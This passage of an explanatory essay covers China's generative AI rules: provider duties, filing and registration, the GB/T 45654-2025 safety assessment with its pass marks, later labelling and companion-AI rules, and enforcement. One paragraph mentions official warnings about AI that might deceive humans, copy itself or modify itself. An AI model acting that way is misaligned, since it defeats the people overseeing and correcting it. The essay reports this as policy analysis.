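"Institutionalized" sounds firmer than "flexible," the word used in August 2023, although both words come from other people's paraphrases of Liang. The two descriptions are compatible, because a system can have settled procedures and still apply different rules to different uses. Liang was probably describing a change in China's system more than a change in his own views. His view of the balance between development and risk prevention seems to have changed little, though in 2026 he acknowledged a tension between them more openly than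 in his "red line" argument. "Dynamic" suggests that the balance should shift with circumstances, but the published account doesn't specify who should adjust it or on what evidence.

Liang Zheng was a little more specific about open-source AI, which he said can spread innovation but needs stronger governance capacity. Asia Society had already identified a gap in the Interim Measures, which do not distinguish between a company that controls access to its model and a developer who posts one for anyone to download, even though that developer can see little of what people do with it.

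## What providers must do and how the rules have been applied

Whether the Interim Measures help or slow a company depends on what they require it to do. Almost every duty in the regulation would apply to, for example, a Hangzhou company that trains its own language model and offers it to the mainland public as a chatbot that also draws pictures on request. Liang does not discuss particular duties or penalties in either his August 2023 sentence or his CGTN interview.

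### From training to the first user

The company's duties start before anyone uses the chatbot. Article 7 of the final text published by the Cyberspace Administration of China requires lawful sources for training data, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Most of the practical detail comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Under the standard, the company must follow the licence terms of open datasets, keep contracts for data it buys, and avoid web pages whose owners have forbidden automated collection. It must also have a record of a user's permission before it trains on anything that user typed.

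Article 8 covers labelling, which means marking examples so that a model can learn from them, for instance by choosing the better of two answers. The company must write clear rules for the people who do this, train them and check samples of their work. The standard also bars people from reviewing labels in a task where they did the labelling, and requires a reviewer to approve every label meant to make the model safer.

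Article 9 has the widest consequences. It requires providers to sign an agreement with registered users and makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content. Earlier Chinese rules mostly separated content producers from the platforms that carried their content, and a platform was normally liable only if it knew, or should have known, about an infringement. A chatbot company counts as both, because Article 14 also gives it a platform's duty to remove unlawful material. There is good reason to treat the company as a producer, since it chose the training data and tuned the model, and so shapes every answer in a way that a forum owner doesn't shape posts. But users shape the answers too. Article 4 binds both providers and users, while Article 21 sets administrative penalties only for providers.

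Once the chatbot is open, Article 10 requires the company to publish the chatbot's intended users and uses. Under Article 11, the company may not unlawfully keep or pass on conversations that identify a user, and it must handle people's requests to see, correct or delete their data. The standard says users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, and if the switch is in a menu, they should reach it in four clicks at most. Article 12 applies the deep synthesis provisions to the chatbot's pictures. Those provisions require an unobtrusive mark on generated content, and a prominent one if the content might mislead the public.

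### An invented conviction

Suppose a user asks the chatbot about a local builder, and it answers that a court convicted him of fraud in 2019. No such trial took place. The builder hears about the answer and complains.

Article 15 requires the company to offer an easy way to complain, publish its procedure and deadline, and tell the builder the result. The false claim damages his reputation, which Article 4(4) forbids, so the company must treat it as unlawful content under Article 14. It must stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, delete it where possible, correct the cause through further training or another method, and report the case to the authorities. Blocking the builder's name would be a crude correction that works at once, but it would also block true answers about him, and the model could still generate false claims that other people have convictions. Article 14 doesn't specify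 whether blocking his name is enough. If the chatbot had only got a museum's opening hours wrong, Article 14 would not apply, because a harmless mistake is not unlawful.

If the user tricked the chatbot into writing the story to ruin a competitor, the company would also have to act against the user, by measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. A user the company suspends by mistake can complain, but the Measures create no appeal procedure. Officials can inspect the company under Article 19, and if it refuses to correct the fault, they can suspend the service under Article 21.

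The Measures give the builder no right to damages, so he would have to sue under general civil law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes China's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination, in which the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, and that a provider's liability depends on fault. The court expected providers to take reasonable technical steps towards accuracy, have a way of correcting errors and tell users about the chatbot's limits. In another case, about an AI search function, the court held that hallucination does not excuse a platform from liability for defamation. The builder therefore has a fair chance of winning if the company ignored his complaint, but a weaker one if it warned users and corrected the claim quickly.

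The Hangzhou court looked at the provider's conduct, which is some evidence against Abiri and Huang's expectation that Chinese law would judge "effective measures" by their results. But this was a civil case, and officials who enforce the Measures could still be stricter.

Responsibility is less clear if the Hangzhou company rents its model from a larger firm. Both may then be providers under Article 22, and the Measures do not divide the duties between them. The Hangzhou company can see the conversation and delete the answer, but only the supplier can retrain the model, and it probably does not know about the builder. The two companies can agree by contract who informs whom and who pays, but their contract does not bind the regulator.

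The deep synthesis provisions already have a separate category for companies that only supply technology, so the CAC could have made a similar distinction here. It could, for instance, give model makers more room to experiment, put most of the checks on the company that deals with the public, and protect that company from liability if it follows set steps. But the company dealing with the public may be a start-up that cannot examine the model it rents.

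### Filing, registration and the "licence" question

Asian Legal Business reported that eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the Chinese public in late August 2023, two weeks after the Measures took effect. Angela Huyue Zhang counts eleven approvals. The counts may differ because some companies opened later or with less publicity.

A company like the one in Hangzhou must complete two kinds of filing. For the algorithm filing, which Article 17 requires, it enters in the CAC's register what its algorithm does, where it uses the algorithm and how it assesses the algorithm's safety. Service filing covers the chatbot as a whole. The CAC says it carries out service filing under the Interim Measures, although no article sets out the procedure. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set the first technical requirements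 for service filing in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which instructs companies to submit a safety assessment report when they file.

A lighter procedure, called registration (登记, *dengji*), covers applications that call a model which has already completed service filing. Local CAC offices handle registration. An application that is already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

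By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, and they outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133 in September and October 2026. The growth shows that filing has not kept companies out of the market in large numbers. It doesn't show how strict the procedure is, because the CAC's announcement doesn't say how many applicants were refused or gave up.

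People in the market soon began to talk of "licences". Hilda Li, a partner at the law firm Shihui Partners, told Asian Legal Business that, strictly speaking, the Measures never use the term "examination and approval" and only refer to other rules on assessment and filing. The distinction matters because under China's Administrative Licensing Law a departmental rule cannot create a licence. Article 23 of the Measures also treats licences separately, as something other legislation may require.

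Li is right about the text, but for the company in Hangzhou, filing is in effect a licence. Legal 500 describes it as something a provider must complete before launch, and the safety assessment has pass marks that a model can miss.

Officials can answer that they help companies through the filing process. In February 2026 the Beijing city government said that it had introduced one-on-one guidance and that companies there had filed 216 models, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city was promoting itself, and two months is still a real delay in this industry. The delay is probably shorter for later versions of a chatbot. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after an important update, and the CAC's announcement for September and October 2026 lists only one filed service whose details had changed.

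### What the safety assessment measures

The 2024 document was a technical paper of the committee. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which is not binding in itself, but Legal 500 notes that regulators widely refer to such standards when they judge compliance. The standard lists 31 risks:

- eight kinds of content that violate the core socialist values, such as incitement to subversion, harm to the national image, and false and harmful information
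- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their reputation
- two failings, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, that count only in sensitive services such as medical information

The main checks, with the sample sizes that the standard gives as a reference method, are these.

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
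|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
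| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | Refuses at most 5% |

A model can thus give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and pass. The test is stricter than this suggests, because the questions deliberately target the listed risks and the assessor judges the model's output before any filtering. A weakness is that the 90 per cent threshold applies to the whole test, not to each risk. The standard requires only 20 questions on some risks, such as damage to a person's reputation. That is one per cent of a bank of 2,000, so a model that failed all of them could still pass easily.

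Together, the requirements in the last two rows of the table prevent a company from passing by making its chatbot decline everything political. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers to many of these questions, which takes more work than blocking keywords.

These numbers address part of the complaint that the Measures are too vague to follow. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. Tsinghua University did too, though Liang is not among the named drafters. The questions the standard leaves open are mostly legal. It does not define which services can influence public opinion, or specify how thoroughly the Hangzhou company must correct its model after the builder's complaint.

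Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, defends the approach behind such gaps. Zhang, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that small, fast and targeted rules keep pace with technology and that regulators can refine them over time. She and her university are both listed among the drafters of the standard, so she has inside knowledge of the system and a stake in it. She also writes that the Measures concentrate on services and leave space for development "at the model level". That is true of a model in a laboratory, but a company that wants to open its chatbot to the public has to pass tests of the model itself, covering its training data and its unfiltered answers.

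The assessment has little to do with the uncontrollable AI that worried Liang in his CGTN interview. The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of this. The 2025 standard omits the chapter containing this warning, and none of the 31 risks concerns loss of control. TC260 covers AI risks more broadly in a governance framework, which reached its third version in September 2026. Morrison Foerster lists the framework among China's non-mandatory standards.

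Small firms have a stronger complaint. Under the standard, a start-up with ten employees needs the same question banks as Baidu, which it should update every month, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. The number of staff who monitor the service is one of the few requirements that shrink with its size. Registration is the best reply to this complaint, since a start-up can build on a filed model and register with its local office. But it then depends on a larger company, and its choice of suppliers is limited because the 2024 document required services built on someone else's foundation model to use one on file with the regulator.

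### The rules added since 2025

If the Hangzhou company opened its chatbot today, it could not rely on Article 12 alone for labelling. Separate labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. They cover text and audio as well as pictures and video, and require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. According to the law firm Han Kun, the hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label, so a social network now has duties too when someone posts the chatbot's drawing on it.

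The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, changed the company's daily work less. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and to strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. According to Legal 500, the article sets no detailed duties for companies, but it gives later AI rules a basis in national law. Any change in the law's penalties also applies to chatbot companies through Article 21 of the Interim Measures.

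The company would face much heavier duties if it added a virtual friend. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services, which also restrict passing users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The measures have been in force since July and apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional contact, but not to ordinary question-answering chatbots or work assistants.

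A provider of such a service must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. If a user threatens suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Han Kun lists several occasions for a security assessment, including when the service launches and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These rules come closer than the Interim Measures to the "classified and graded supervision" of Article 3, because the duties depend on what a service does and partly on how many people use it.

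### Enforcement

For almost three years, the rules developed faster than their visible enforcement. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications. Its targets included unfiled services, weak content review, poor control of training data and missing labels. In June, the CAC opened a public platform for complaints about AI. By July, it had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of unlawful information in the campaign's first phase.

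The first figure is far larger than the total of about 2,200 services and applications that companies had filed or registered by the end of October. Even if every one of those had faced action, most of the products in the campaign would have been on neither list. Some may not have needed their own entry, and "action" can mean anything from a warning to removal. Still, a large part of the market was evidently operating outside the procedure that the best-known companies had gone through in 2023.

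In a note on its 2026 translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Some providers have faced penalties more serious than an order to correct a fault. In January 2026, a court heard the appeal in a case that the law firm Merits & Tree describes as China's first criminal conviction of an AI service provider over pornographic content.
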